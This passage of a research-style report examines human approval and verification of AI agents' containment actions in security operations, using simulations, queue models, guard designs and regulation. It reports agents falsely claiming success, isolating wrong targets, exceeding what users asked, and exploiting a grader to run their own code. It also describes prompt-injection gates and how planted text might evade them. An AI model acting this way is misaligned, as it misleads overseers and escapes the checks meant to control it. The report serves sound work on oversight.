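| A test in a replica | The place where the action runs | The replica lacks something that the real network contains |
| A safe repeat of the attack | The test of the route | The intruder has another route |

A second model is the easiest check to add, but it may contribute little. Advani had five models judge conversations and measured how well they distinguished false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best result was 0.64, and supplying the full task specification didn't improve it. The judges tended to treat confident wording as evidence of completion. They were older than today's leading models, so newer ones might do better.

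A simple classifier based on word patterns scored about 0.83 on new tasks. When it flagged 10% of conversations for review, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, although half of its flags were wrong. The classifier also relied on text, and in a small test, rewriting honest reports of failure in a confident style changed the results for both classifiers and judges in 20% to 25% of cases.

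A second model can do better if it has different evidence. In the simulated incident described earlier, an analyst agent recognised from its own log that the lead agent had contained the wrong gateway. But *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* also reports that the analyst entered the lead's gateway in the "contained host" field of its final record, even though its written account named the right machine and said containment was unconfirmed. Software that read only that field would have missed the objection.

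Another data source may explain the low rate of false success in the telecom tests, where the simulated customer could check whether the phone worked. In the airline and retail tests, only the agent could act on the system. Advani cautions that telecom was a single setting that differed in other ways too. In a SOC, two logs that look independent may both draw on the same directory, so an error in the directory would affect both.

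A deterministic check applies a fixed rule, such as "the account has no open session", so confident wording can't influence it, but it can miss whatever the rule doesn't cover. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) makes this point about software tests, which pass when the damage is in a part they don't examine. The agent must also be unable to alter the check. In an earlier version of Incident-Arena, an agent exploited a flaw to run its own code on the system that graded it.

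A replica, such as the digital twin that can provide feedback when a planner abstains, lets a team try an action or repeat an attack without risking the live service. But the team can copy only what it knows about. The intruder at Cloudflare created an account that looked like an employee's. A replica built from the company's staff list would have left that account out, so every test could have passed without covering it.

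Repeating the attack directly tests only the route the team already knows. In one of STAIR's examples, an attacker sends a web server a crafted database query that exposes private records. The system blocks queries that match its pattern, and the repeated attack fails while the website stays up. A differently worded query might still get through. On a live network, the team would also need a harmless version of the attack, such as one that requests a dummy record.

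A hypothetical example shows why shared errors should guide the choice of checks. Suppose an agent makes 100 false reports of successful isolation. In 40 cases the console was wrong, in 30 the agent misread a correct record, and in 30 the intruder had moved to an unlisted machine. A second model that reads the same records and catches 80% of the misreadings would find 24 of the 100. Switch logs that reveal 90% of failed isolations would find 63 of the 70 cases in the first two groups. Adding the second model to the switch logs would raise the total only to about 65, because the logs would miss just three misreadings. A search for other affected machines that succeeds half the time would find another 15.

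## How much work does approval put on responders?

A responder who is checking one recommendation can't look at another, so the protection that approval gives depends on how many requests reach each responder and how long each request takes to check.

### The parts of a review

Reading the recommendation is usually the shortest part of the job. Suppose the agent asks to isolate the payment server. In this hypothetical breakdown, the work takes ten minutes if the recommendation is right:

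| Part | What the responder does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the recommendation | Finds the claim, the target and the proposed action | 1 |
| Checking evidence | Opens the 02:16 login record and phones the payments team about the scheduled task | 4 |
| Judging disruption | Finds out how many payments would fail and who depends on them | 2 |
| Authorising | Records the decision and its reason | 1 |
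| Confirming the result | Reads the checks at 02:25 and again at 03:20 | 2 |
| Undoing mistakes | Reconnects the server and helps staff rerun failed payments | 0, or 180 if the isolation was wrong |

The second and third parts are hard to shorten. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. "Isolate PAY-01" is a complete command, but it doesn't include the fact that the payments team created the suspicious task.

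Approval requests often leave out even the direct effect of the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study from outside security operations, examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling people's files. In 31 of them, an uninformative approval prompt contributed to the problem. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

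### When does checking save work?

An AI system saves labour only if checking its work costs less than doing the work. Suppose that a responder needs M minutes to investigate and contain a threat by hand, and C minutes to check a recommendation. She rejects a share r of the recommendations and then starts again from scratch. She wrongly approves a further share u that she would have got right on her own, and each of these takes U minutes to undo. The system saves time if

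C + r·M + u·U < M

With M = 25, C = 10, r = 30%, u = 2% and U = 180, the left-hand side is 10 + 7.5 + 3.6, or about 21 minutes, so the system saves about four minutes per case. If checking took 15 minutes, the total would be about 26 minutes and she would do better without the system.

*From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language models in security operations, likewise adds the time spent on a failed AI-assisted attempt to the time needed to redo the task. It puts the time saving in security work at 22% to 30%, but notes that the studies behind this range don't measure the effort of correcting wrong output separately. In one of them, a randomised trial, analysts worked 22% to 26% faster with AI, but experts were about 26% slower on a response task. That task is probably the closest to containment, and an organisation would want experts to approve an action such as isolating a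 payment server.

People can also misjudge how much time AI tools save them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of experienced software developers who thought AI tools had made them more productive when the tools had slowed them down. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown may no longer hold, but a SOC that wants to know whether its own system saves work should measure how long reviews take instead of relying on reviewers' estimates.

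Accuracy is a poor guide to how many reviews a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison from outside security in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy. To reach the same 76% reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A likely reason is that the second system's mistakes were easier to spot in advance.

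An increase in the number of cases can also cancel out the time saved on each one. If an AI system cuts the work per case from 25 minutes to 21 but recommends 50% more actions, the total workload rises by about a quarter.

### A simulated trade between speed and missed attacks

Jérémy Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, from November 2026, includes a rare direct comparison of human and automatic containment. It simulates 73 attacks on a company of 200 people over a day and a half, under three policies. Under the first, a person reviews every alert. Under the second, a language model reads each alert first. If it judges the activity malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8, the system isolates the machine or account immediately. If it judges the activity benign, the system closes the alert. All other alerts go to a person. The third policy works the same way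 but requires a confidence of 0.95.

| | Person reviews every alert | Automatic at 0.8 | Automatic at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained (of 73) | 32 | 17 | Not given |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes | Not given |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 | Not given |
| Automatic actions a day | – | 16 | 14 |
| Wrongful actions a day | – | 2 | 1.3 |

The automatic policy was much faster but contained about half as many attacks, mainly because the model closed alerts about real attacks as benign. The detection software had raised alerts on 39 of the 73 attacks. When Canale gave those alerts to two of Google's Gemini models, one closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks, and the other did so for 17. The automatic policy contained 15 fewer attacks than the other policy, which is within that range.

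The median times therefore describe different sets of attacks. The 8.9 minutes covers only the 17 attacks that the automatic policy contained, fewer than half of the 39 that the software had detected. With human review, 32 of the 39 were contained. If missed attacks are included and treated as never contained, the typical detected attack under automation has no containment time.

The stricter threshold probably recovered few of the missed attacks, because requiring more confidence before isolating a machine doesn't stop the model from closing an alert. One of the wrongful actions isolated an engineer while the company needed them to handle an incident.

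Over the day and a half, responders did 105 more reviews with human review than with automation and contained 15 more attacks, or seven extra reviews for each additional attack. At ten minutes per review, that is 70 minutes of work, which is a small amount for stopping an intruder. Responders in a real SOC would spend much more time per additional attack, because 57% of the simulated alerts concerned real attacks, while nearly all alerts in most SOCs are false.

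The simulation also models human review only as a random delay based on working hours, and describes no reviewer mistakes. This favours human review, but probably not enough to reverse the result. Reviewers would have to dismiss 15 of the 32 attacks (47%) before the automatic policy contained as many.

Canale recommends a different design, in which fixed rules send the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, bypassing the model. In that system, 80% of detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The model removed no detected attacks from the analysts' queue in the first three simulated periods and removed four in the next three. This design also saved less work, partly because so many of the alerts were real. In the first three periods, analysts received 124 alerts a day, compared with 162 without the model.

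### One reviewer and a queue

A simulation that draws delays from a fixed distribution doesn't capture how they would grow in a SOC when alerts pile up. At ten minutes each, 76 reviews take almost 13 hours, more than one person can do in a shift.

Suppose requests arrive at random and one reviewer handles them in order. A review takes ten minutes on average, but some take two minutes and others half an hour. The usual model assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common, long ones are rare, and an unfinished review needs another ten minutes on average, however long it has already taken.

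Let λ be the number of requests per minute and W the mean total time from request to decision, including the wait. The average number of unfinished requests is then λ·W. (If one arrives every 20 minutes and each stays for 20 minutes, there is one on average.) A new request has to wait ten minutes for each of those ahead of it and then takes ten minutes itself:

W = 10·λ·W + 10

which gives

W = 10 / (1 − 10·λ)

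At three requests an hour, λ is 0.05 and W is 20 minutes. At five an hour, W is 60 minutes.

| Requests an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Mean total time | One request in ten takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 12 minutes | 28 minutes |
| 3 | 50% | 20 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 4 | 67% | 30 minutes | 69 minutes |
| 5 | 83% | 60 minutes | 138 minutes |
| 5.5 | 92% | 120 minutes | 276 minutes |
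| 6 | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When a reviewer is idle for only one minute in six, a decision already takes an hour, though a manager might think she has time to spare. In the earlier payment server example, waiting for a review was worthwhile only if the decision came in less than 80 minutes. About 2% of requests take longer than that when three arrive an hour, rising to 26% when five do.

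When a reviewer is near capacity, small changes in review time have large effects. At five requests an hour, cutting the average review from ten minutes to eight reduces the mean total time from 60 minutes to 24. At 12 minutes per review, the reviewer never catches up. An explanation that takes two more minutes to read could therefore do more harm by delaying requests than good by improving decisions, unless the SOC adds staff. With ten-minute reviews, a second reviewer would cut the mean total time from 60 minutes to about 12.

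When requests arrive faster than people can review them, some go unreviewed. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 report by the security vendor Vectra AI in which SOC teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not act on 67% of them.

### Bursts during an attack

The queue model assumes that requests arrive independently, but an attack produces many related requests at once. If the intruder reaches several machines and the agent sends 12 requests at 02:20, the reviewer finishes the first at about 02:30 and the last at about 04:20, and the mean total time is 65 minutes. If the 12 requests had arrived at random over four hours (the three-an-hour row of the table), the mean would have been 20 minutes.

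The delay also does more damage in a burst, because the intruder can move to any machine still waiting for approval while the reviewer handles the others. An intruder who knows that a person approves every action could even set off false alarms to lengthen the queue.

Related requests share some evidence. If all 12 depend on the 02:10 sign-in, the responder needs to verify it only once. This helps only if the software groups the requests. In the design that Canale recommends, each detected attack produced an average of 4.3 separate case files for analysts to open, because the system raised alerts on every machine and account that the attack touched and did not merge them.

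Reviewers may also have less attention to give during an attack. Conklin and colleagues argue this about a sailor who monitors a submarine's networks alongside its combat systems. The sailor is busiest in situations such as a crowded passage near the surface, when an intrusion would also do the most harm. Systems that send people the riskiest cases usually assume that the reviewer's capacity is constant. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating it from data the submarine already records, such as depth and the number of nearby vessels, and holding back low-value alerts when capacity is low. They have not tested the idea, and they call the link between those data and review quality a hypothesis.

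The equivalent in a SOC is a responder who has to approve actions while briefing managers and answering calls from employees who can't sign in. Each review would then take her longer than ten minutes, while the number of requests is rising.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. The best measurements come from outside security operations, mostly from people supervising AI agents that write software or run errands.

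According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic acknowledges that most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so a careful reviewer might approve nearly as many. The share of dangerous commands that people block is a better measure of how well they review. Hyrax, in a second-hand account of the announcement, reports that testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing human approval as the default, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

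Fatigue seems to explain why the share of dangerous commands testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, but not why they missed 83% early on. They may not have understood what the commands did. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People may read a plan more carefully because it shows what the agent is trying to achieve.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people with no professional software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 96 of 238 overreaching actions, or 40%. Excluding a harmless call to the airport, which most of them allowed, the rate was 32%.

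A second group of 44 saw ten prompts because a model approved the other eight actions. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight in the first group, but allowed slightly more of the excessive actions (46%). So fewer prompts did not make these participants more cautious. The first group's 18 prompts in under three minutes may have been too few to tire anyone, and some participants may have allowed an action because it seemed useful. A responder could approve an unnecessary isolation for the same reason, and rules that reduce the number of approvals would not prevent that.

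Heavy prompting can also lead people to turn approval off. In 80 of the 290 reports of mishandled files, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes this to the hundreds of prompts users would otherwise have to answer in a session.

A system that learns from past approvals could make the problem worse. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they supervise coding agents. Time pressure and trust, as well as an action's consequences, affected how carefully people reviewed it. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. Fifty approved isolations in a row are therefore weak evidence that the next one can go ahead without a responder's approval.

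To detect fatigue, a SOC could adapt two measures that Ndichu and colleagues define for alerts. The first is the share of alerts that get no decision. The second is how far an analyst's accuracy falls between the start of a shift and a later point. Measuring accuracy requires cases with known answers, so the SOC would have to plant some.

### Rare errors are harder to catch

*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of staff in several SOCs, reports that over-reliance on AI is already a central concern among practitioners. Analysts spend much of their time verifying false alarms, which makes them more likely to overlook a real attack. Someone reviewing a good AI system instead sees mostly correct recommendations and has to catch the occasional wrong one. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which is mainly about language models, summarises research on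 human monitoring as showing that people get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied people working with an AI agent whose output sometimes contained silent defects, which caused no visible failure. When the previous task had failed visibly, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects. When one correct task came between the visible failure and the silent defect, they fixed 1 of 11. The samples are small and the study was not about security, but the results suggest that a visible failure makes people more careful only briefly. Participants were often highly confident after missing a defect, and learning the outcome of one round did not correct their confidence in the next.

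As an AI system improves, reviewing it may therefore become less productive for two reasons: there are fewer errors to find, and the reviewer is worse at finding them. Here are two hypothetical systems, with reviews of ten minutes each:

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10% | 1% |
| Share of them the reviewer catches | 80% | 14% |
| Wrong actions that go ahead, per 1,000 | 20 | 8.6 |
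| Reviews for each error caught | 12.5 | 714 |
| Reviewer's time for each error caught | 2 hours | 119 hours |

The organisation is still better off with the stronger system, because fewer wrong actions go ahead. But the reviewer now works about three weeks for each mistake she catches. That much work could be worthwhile to prevent a wrongful isolation of the payment server, which would cost $200,000, but not of a laptop, which would cost $500.

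### Responsibility for a decision nobody had time to check

An approval gate records that a named person authorised the action. If the action turns out to be wrong, that record makes the responder look responsible, even if she had no real chance to check it. In Yan's experiment, a third group of participants set their own rules in advance about which actions needed their approval. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, 133 (90%) had a person's explicit approval, so an investigator who read only the log would blame the user for them.

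Responders may often have no time to check requests. If a SOC requires a decision within 15 minutes, the reviewer in the queue example can finish 53% of requests in time when she gets three an hour, and 22% when she gets five. She has to let the others run late, reject them unread or approve them unread. The manager who set the deadline and the staffing made that outcome unavoidable, so holding only the responder to account would be unfair. She is still responsible for approving a request that she had the time, evidence and authority to refuse.

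A more informative record would show how long the request waited, how many others were open, which evidence the responder looked at and how much time she had. It could also let her mark an action as "approved without checking", so that nobody later mistakes an emergency decision for a verified one. Asking her afterwards whether she checked would be less reliable, because the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were confident about defects they had missed. The record should also include the exact command, so that a responder isn't held responsible for a change she never saw. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that the action an agent executes can differ from the one the user approved.

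The same applies to decisions that software makes in place of people. Conklin and colleagues propose a design that records every case it withholds from the operator, so that someone can later review the decision to withhold it.

### Losing the skill to check

Responders who only review recommendations may gradually lose the ability to investigate for themselves, and newcomers may never learn how. They need that ability to recognise bad recommendations and to contain attacks when the AI system is unavailable.

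Most analysts at the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied were students who worked 10 to 20 hours a week for one or two years, and the job was also part of their education. They learned by sorting alerts, which required knowledge of the university's own systems and users as well as formal procedures. That local knowledge let them correct the AI assistant about the Cloudflare tunnels. If the assistant had handled all the alerts from the beginning, later analysts might not have known enough to correct it.

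Direct evidence of skill loss in security work is lacking. The closest evidence is a programming study, cited by Salerno and colleagues, in which students using coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well. However, *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) quotes a newly recruited SOC analyst who thought an AI investigation tool could help train beginners because it shows them how to start. This is an opinion, not a measurement of what the recruit learned. Both could be true, since a tool that demonstrates an investigation may teach more than one that gives only a verdict.

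Conklin and colleagues suggest regularly sending people a sample of the cases that software would otherwise handle, so they keep practising their judgement. A SOC could go further and have analysts investigate some cases by hand before they see the AI's answer. If a case takes 25 minutes by hand and 21 with the system, as in the earlier figures, doing this for one case in ten would add about 24 seconds to the average case. The SOC could also use these cases to check whether analysts can still find the right answer on their own.

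## Which actions should wait for a person?

Human approval takes time and attention, so an organisation has to decide in advance which containment actions need it. A person can approve every action that changes something, the system can act alone when the consequences are small, or the system can act first and let a person undo the action. The best policy differs between the finance employee's laptop and the payment server.

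### Approve every change

Under the strictest policy, an AI system can read whatever it needs, but a person must approve any action that changes the network. D3 Security, a vendor, offers this as one of four modes in its product and recommends it for SOCs that are new to AI and for regulated environments.

The best argument for this policy is that AI systems may often choose the wrong target, as every model did in Barnes's simulation. A person may also know things that aren't in the logs, such as that the payments team schedules tasks at night.

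That makes approval valuable for the payment server, where a wrongful isolation costs $200,000. For the laptop, as calculated earlier, waiting costs more than the review saves. Laptop requests would also delay the payment server's review, which matters much more, because both would share a queue.

### Automate by consequence

Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the technology company Dariel, argues in IT-Online that an AI system's authority should depend on what its actions can do. It could isolate one laptop or block a known malicious domain within seconds. It would have less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, affect more of the network or change who has access to what. Some of these would need approval, and others would be prohibited. Slankamenac also wants a company's leaders to decide which processes must not be interrupted, and to accept that perhaps 1% or 2% of automatic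 actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse.

This policy isolates the laptop immediately and leaves the decision about the payment server to a person, which matches the earlier cost calculations. A limit of 1% or 2% is stricter than necessary for laptops, because each mistake costs only about $500.

However, small actions can add up. Isolating 300 laptops closes the office, even if each isolation is minor and within the rules, so the policy also needs a limit on the total. A machine's importance can also change, for example during an incident, when the company needs the engineer who uses it.

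Some proposals also let trust in the system offset the consequences. Mohsin and colleagues define five levels of autonomy for a SOC. As the level rises, people move from approving actions to monitoring them, and finally out of the process. The appropriate autonomy, A, is

A = 1 − (λ₁·C + λ₂·R)·(1 − T)

where C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is trust in the system, all from 0 to 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. Suppose both weights are 0.5, complexity is 0.4 and trust is 0.8. For a laptop with a risk of 0.2, A is 0.94, which is in the range for full autonomy. For the payment server, with the maximum risk of 1, A is still 0.86. If trust reaches 1, A is 1 whatever the risk.

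That is a poor rule for the payment server, because a trusted system's rare mistake there does as much damage as a less trusted system's. The formula also assigns more trust to more explainable systems, but explanations can increase trust without improving decisions.

### Act first and undo mistakes

Acting first starts containment immediately, and a mistake lasts only until someone reverses it. For the laptop, this is clearly better than waiting.

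For the payment server, it depends on how the disruption builds up. Suppose the $200,000 accumulates evenly over four hours and stops as soon as someone reconnects the server. As before, there is a 60% chance that the attack is real and has reached the server, and a 30-minute review catches 80% of wrongful isolations. A mistake that the reviewer catches then costs $25,000 instead of $200,000. Compared with isolating the server and never reviewing the decision, the average gains are:

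| Policy | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Review, then isolate | $64,000 saved − $24,000 for waiting | $40,000 |
| Isolate, then review and undo | 0.4 × 0.8 × $175,000 | $56,000 |
| End the suspicious session, review, then isolate | $64,000 saved − $9,000 for waiting − $1,000 for ending the session | $54,000 |

Waiting costs less in the last row because ending the session already prevents half of the damage, compared with 80% for isolation.

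Acting first is slightly better, but only if the disruption is almost completely reversible. If the company loses more than about $7,000 the moment the server goes offline, for example because payments in progress fail, it does better to end the session and review before isolating the server. Someone also has to notice the mistake, because being able to undo the isolation doesn't help if nobody looks for four hours.

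### Separating the proposal from the authorisation

Whichever policy an organisation chooses, its software has to enforce it. *Guarded Tool-Using LLM Agents for Incident Response* describes the Guarded Incident Response Agent (GIRA), a design that separates proposing an action from authorising it. Patel, who designed it, had noticed that an AI assistant at Amazon executed each command a few hundred milliseconds after proposing it, with essentially nothing in between. GIRA puts five gates there:

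1. **Policy.** Rules define what the agent may do at all. If it has only read access, it can't isolate a machine, however it words the request.
2. **Schema.** The command must have exactly the arguments the tool expects, with permitted values. A tool that requires a device ID would reject "the payment server".
3. **Risk.** Each tool has a risk score, and the agent has a limit. In Patel's examples, restarting a machine scores 7 and deleting customer data in bulk scores 10.
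4. **Injection detection.** A separate classifier looks for planted instructions in the logs and tickets that the agent reads.
5. **Escalation.** If a command passes the other gates but its risk is above a set level, the software asks a person instead of executing it.

The gates can block a command, escalate it or turn it into a dry run, which reports what the command would do without doing it. For the payment server, a dry run could list the connections that isolation would cut. This would show the responder what isolation would disrupt, which approval requests often leave out.

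The order of the gates is slightly confusing. Injection detection comes fourth, but Patel wants it to catch planted text before the model sees that text, so the check has to run before the model proposes anything.

The design was tested in a simulator with five incidents and 2,250 runs. Without gates, the agent executed injected commands in 64% of cases. This fell to 4% with only policy and schema checks, and to zero with all the gates. The full design also took more steps to mitigate an incident, 4.7 compared with 2.4.

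These results measure the gates more than the agent, because the tests used a mock planner instead of the language model. If the runs were split equally among the nine versions tested, each had 250, so a true failure rate of about 1% could still have produced no failures. A real intruder could also keep rewording the planted text until it got past the gates.

The risk scores would need to depend on the target as well as the tool. If isolation had the same score for every target, the software would either ask a person before isolating any laptop or isolate the payment server without asking.

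### Checking a plan against explicit rules

GIRA checks one command at a time. Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, tested software that checks a whole response plan before an analyst reads it. A plan can contain five actions: collect forensic evidence, isolate a machine, reset administrator credentials, block an outgoing address, and restore a machine. The software applies three kinds of rule in order:

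1. **Mandatory containment.** If the logs show a reverse shell, a connection from a compromised machine that lets an intruder type commands on it, the plan must include isolation. The software adds it if it is missing.
2. **Evidence preservation.** A plan must collect evidence before restoring a machine, because restoration can destroy it. The software inserts the missing step.
3. **Approval.** Isolating or restoring a machine requires evidence of approval. Without it, the software removes the action or, in an alternative mode, defers it to a person.

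If a plan contains only an unapproved restoration, the software adds evidence collection and then removes the restoration, leaving only evidence collection. It uses fixed rules rather than a second language model, so the same plan always gets the same result.

Barbieri and colleagues used 200 closed incidents from one financial-sector SOC. They chose the incidents for variety rather than to represent the SOC's usual workload. Two models each planned a response to every incident twice, once with the rules in the prompt and once without, producing 800 plans.

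| Plans that broke a rule | Rules not in prompt | Rules in prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

Telling Claude the rules made it break them much more often, mostly by proposing to restore machines. The study doesn't establish why, but mentioning restoration in the rules may have made the model more likely to suggest it. The result supports Slankamenac's advice to enforce important limits through the agent's permissions rather than rely on its prompt.

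The software removed 466 unapproved actions: 431 restorations and 35 isolations. The rules on mandatory containment and evidence applied to none of the 800 plans, so the main experiment doesn't show how well they work. A separate check with 14 actions and 18 rules confirmed that the software can add and reorder steps, but it didn't measure how often models need this.

The evidence on approval is also weaker than it looks, because the dataset had no approval logs and approval was inferred from the analysts' recorded work. The models proposed 35 isolations that the analysts had not carried out, and the software removed the same number. An isolation therefore seems to have counted as approved if the analyst had also carried it out. This would explain why the analysts had no violations and why removing actions never reduced a plan's overlap with theirs. In a live incident, the analyst hasn't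 acted yet, so the software would need real approval records.

Asking a person to approve the actions instead of removing them would avoid discarding good proposals, but it would create 0.37 to 0.91 approval requests per incident, depending on the model and prompt.

### A compliant plan can name the wrong target

A plan can satisfy all these rules and still isolate the wrong machine. SOCpilot checks the names and order of the actions, but its rules cannot distinguish one machine from another. "Isolate host" is the same action whether the host is the finance employee's laptop or the payment server. The dataset's measure of a machine's importance doesn't help either, because it is copied from the severity of the incident.

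In the finance employee's case, the agent might propose collecting evidence and then isolating PAY-01 because an old log links it to the intruder's address. If a responder has approved isolation, the plan passes even if she thought she was approving it for the laptop. An approval should therefore apply to an exact device ID and expire if the target changes.

A compliant plan can also omit important actions. Across the 800 plans, the models left out 515 administrator credential resets and 43 isolations that the analysts had carried out. No rule required those actions, so the software did not add them.

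Agent-Lock, a design by Addington, checks an agent's plans against the organisation's records of its machines, accounts and approved changes. It also requires the network's monitoring and sign-in systems to remain reachable, and limits how many machines and accounts the agent can affect in a given period. These checks could stop an agent from isolating a domain controller or 300 laptops. In a test on 50 synthetic incidents, the design blocked high-risk actions that an unguarded agent took and allowed most valid actions.

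An inventory can show that PAY-01 processes payments, but it can't show whether an intruder is on it.

### Matching approval to the action

A policy for the invented company might look like this:

| Action | Can it be undone? | Reach | Disruption | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End one session | The user signs in again | One account | Low | None |
| Isolate an employee's laptop | Yes, with one click | One employee | Low | None for the first five laptops in an incident, then a responder |
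| Disable an employee's account | Yes, quickly | One employee, on every system | Medium | None for ordinary accounts; a responder for administrators |
| Block an address that others use | Yes, by removing the rule | Everyone who uses it | Unknown until someone checks | A responder |
| Isolate the payment server | Yes, but failed payments need repair | All customers | High | A responder who has consulted the payments team |
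| Restore a machine from backup | Not fully; it can destroy evidence | One machine and its users | Medium to high | A responder, after evidence collection |
| Delete logs | Perhaps not | The whole investigation | Loss of evidence | Always a person |

As the payment server shows, an action isn't safe to automate just because it can be undone. Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix, summarised on the website of SANS, a security training organisation, uses a better test: a person should approve an action if nobody could undo it before the damage spreads. Zeltser adds that making an action easier to reverse can justify more autonomy. For example, an agent that quarantines suspicious emails needs less supervision than one that deletes them.

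### Time limits

A containment action can have an expiry time, so that a mistaken one ends even if nobody notices the mistake. The system could isolate the finance employee's laptop until 09:00, when someone can ask her about the sign-in. She would lose little work overnight.

Briefly isolating the payment server is harder to justify. By the figures above, half an hour offline costs $25,000 and prevents an average of $24,000 in damage, so it is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to investigate.

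Automatic release also helps an intruder who is willing to wait. Before releasing a machine, the system should check for signs that the attack is continuing, such as repeated attempts to reach the intruder's server. If it finds any, it should extend the isolation and alert a responder.

### When nobody answers

Suppose that at 02:24 the agent requests approval to isolate the payment server and nobody responds. The system can act anyway, hold the request or escalate it to someone else.

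If the system acts when nobody answers a request for approval, an intruder who wants the company to disconnect its own server could plant false evidence at a time when nobody is likely to answer. If the system waits instead, a real intruder has the rest of the night to continue. In Patel's description of GIRA, a high-risk command goes to a reviewer instead of running, so it does not run if the reviewer never answers. Escalation may find someone who can decide, but the system still needs a rule for when nobody can be reached.

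How long the system waits for a person's approval should depend on the action. It should wait indefinitely before deleting logs, because waiting does little harm and deletion may be permanent. It should never have to ask before acting on a single laptop.

For the payment server, the system should end the suspicious session immediately and contact the on-call responder, then the payments manager. At 60% confidence, isolating the server would cost more on average than the losses it prevented, so the server should stay online while the system keeps trying to reach someone. At 75%, isolation is worthwhile, but a review first would save $40,000 on average by catching mistakes. Each minute of waiting costs about $375, so the system should isolate the server if no one has made a decision after about an hour and 45 minutes.

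If the system acts because nobody answered, the log should name the rule that authorised the action and the person who owns that rule. It shouldn't record the responder who didn't answer as having approved the action.

### Who grants the authority, and for how long?

An organisation can easily forget why an agent has permission to isolate machines, or who agreed to it. Zeltser's matrix records this, with one row for each kind of security work, such as isolating laptops after an alert. Each row lists how independently the agent may act, who is accountable for its actions, where a person can approve or reverse them, what harm remains possible, and when the permission expires.

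An AI agent can have one of five levels of independence. At the lowest, a person does all the work, and at the second, the agent only recommends actions. At the third, it acts with approval for each step. At the fourth, it acts alone within limits, and at the fifth, it acts alone and its actions are audited later. The level can differ by type of action, so an agent might read logs freely but need approval to delete anything. Permission to make reversible changes would cover isolating both the laptop and the payment server, so the permission should also be limited to specific machines.

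The accountable person decides whether to renew the permission, based on the agent's record. If the permission expires before they renew it, the agent goes back to asking for approval. The company should therefore set the permission to expire during working hours, or laptop isolations could start waiting for approval overnight. A row can also list events that reopen the decision early, such as two wrongful isolations in three months or a significant change to the agent's model.

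An agent needs a long record of correct actions to justify giving it more independence. If it makes 20 correct isolations in a row, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 2%, the upper end of Slankamenac's range, would take about 150 correct isolations in a row. A busy SOC might reach that number for laptops before the vendor changes the model, but no company will isolate its payment server 150 times, so the decision for that server has to rest on how much harm a mistake would do.

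### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that might require human oversight of these tools. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a system that acts first under close supervision could comply.

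Most AI containment tools probably aren't high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in critical digital infrastructure and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply, but recital 55 says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals guide how courts interpret a law but are not binding, and this one doesn't cover components that also have other purposes. A tool that an employer also used to evaluate its staff's behaviour could be high-risk because of that use.

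Article 14 also doesn't apply yet. The EU has postponed the duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The *National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the change had entered into force.

### What national agencies advise

Official guidance recommends more human approval than the AI Act requires, but it is not legally binding. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It covers AI agents in general, including the risk that malicious text in an email could make an agent download malware.

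According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agencies recommend human approval for actions where mistakes could have serious consequences, such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. TechInformed adds that they want requests to delete logs held until a person reviews them. This advice is close to deciding what to automate based on the consequences, and it supports holding a log deletion when no reviewer responds.

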